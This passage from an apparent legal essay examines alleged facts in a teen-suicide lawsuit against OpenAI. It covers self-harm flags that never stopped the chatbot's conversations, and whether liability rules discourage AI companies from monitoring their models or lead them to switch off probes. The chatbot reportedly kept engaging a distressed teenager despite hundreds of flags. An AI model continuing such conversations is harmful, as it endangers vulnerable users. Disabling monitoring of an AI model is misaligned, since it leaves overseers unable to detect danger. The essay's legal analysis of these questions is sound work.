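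All the figures here are the parents' allegations. The system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The chatbot's memory feature had recorded his age. OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although they were able to and already refused requests for copyrighted text. The system scored the last photograph he uploaded, on the day he died, at 0%.

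The alleged division resembles the one in the hospital case, with one part of a product registering danger while another acts as if there were none. But here the parts are separate pieces of software, and OpenAI decided how to connect them. If a high score had no effect on the chatbot, that was because of how OpenAI built the product, and there is no need to settle what ChatGPT believed. The Raines' claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence, none of which requires a finding that the chatbot had a mental state.

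A score of 90% measures the system's confidence that a message contains a certain kind of content, not its credence that someone will die. The same content could equally appear in an essay about a novel. A single flag would therefore be weak evidence of danger, but hundreds from one teenager, at an increasing rate, would be much stronger. The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to analyse whole conversations, and that it would have revealed the pattern. If so, someone could have read the warning in the pattern, even though nobody acted on the individual scores the system logged. The pattern matters more because the final score was 0%, so a company that relied on scores for single messages would have missed the most dangerous moment.

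What OpenAI foresaw depends on facts that a court has yet to establish. The complaint's paragraphs on scoring describe what the company's systems tracked, but don't identify an employee who read the results. If no one did, the older rule about corporate knowledge would make it hard to say that OpenAI knew about this user. It might still have known that its systems flagged many users in distress and took no further action, which would be foresight about a policy. Scores recorded during the conversations could have prompted OpenAI to act, but scores calculated afterwards with the same tool would show only what it could have found out.

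OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI responded that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death. The first point is evidence of care, but it also suggests that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger. A jury could accept that point and still find that directing him to help was not enough.

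The Raines' case has not reached a verdict, and there appears to have been no ruling on the merits of their claims and no trial date. In February 2026 a judge joined it with eleven others, over the Raines' opposition, and paused them all until a judge was assigned to the group (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules for defective products. Eight state attorneys general brought separate suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

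### Would liability discourage companies from looking?

If reading a warning can make a company reckless, the company may prefer not to read it. Diamantis describes the same problem in ordinary corporate crime. Internal audits help firms prevent offences, but the knowledge they produce can turn otherwise lawful conduct into a crime, so monitoring can leave a firm worse off. This is a practical danger for AI companies. A commentary on the ChatGPT cases in the National Law Review predicts that plaintiffs will seek OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and its records of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

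In an invented example of this incentive, a company's unmonitored agents cause ten serious accidents a year, and the company is found negligent and pays $1 million for each. Monitoring would cost $1 million and prevent six of the accidents. But the company would have had a warning before each of the other four, so a court might find it reckless and make it pay $3 million for each.

| Policy | Accidents | Yearly cost to the company |
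|---|---|---|
| Don't look | 10 | 10 × $1m = $10m |
| Look | 4 | 4 × $3m + $1m = $13m |

The company saves $3 million by not looking, and six more people or businesses suffer an accident.

Courts could change this in two ways. They could treat a warning that the company could easily have read as seriously as one it did read. If the company had to pay $3 million for each of the six accidents that monitoring would have prevented, not monitoring would cost it $22 million. Courts could also be more lenient towards a company that monitored its agent and responded sensibly. If the remaining four accidents happened despite a reasonable response, they were not the result of recklessness, and at $1 million each, they would bring the total cost of monitoring to only $5 million. Ayres and Balkin propose a similar rule for copyright, which would protect a company from liability for what its model produced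 if the company had taken a set of reasonable precautions.

Both remedies have weaknesses. A company may install monitoring mainly for show, which Diamantis notes is a common criticism of corporate compliance programmes. A court would have to examine what happened after an alarm as well as whether there was one. The obviousness factor in Diamantis's test also depends on what similar companies would notice. If one leading developer routinely reads its models' activations, the others will find it harder to argue that nobody could be expected to. But if every developer stopped reading them, the standard would fall for all of them. Only the effort factor would then remain, and it would count against them more heavily as the tools became cheaper.

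Developers have reasons besides the courts to look, since the same tools help them find faults before customers do. The incentive to stop looking is probably strongest after a tool starts producing worrying results. But a company that switched off a probe because it kept giving high readings would be in a worse legal position than one that had never built it. It would already suspect the danger, and switching off the probe would be the kind of deliberate step that wilful blindness requires.
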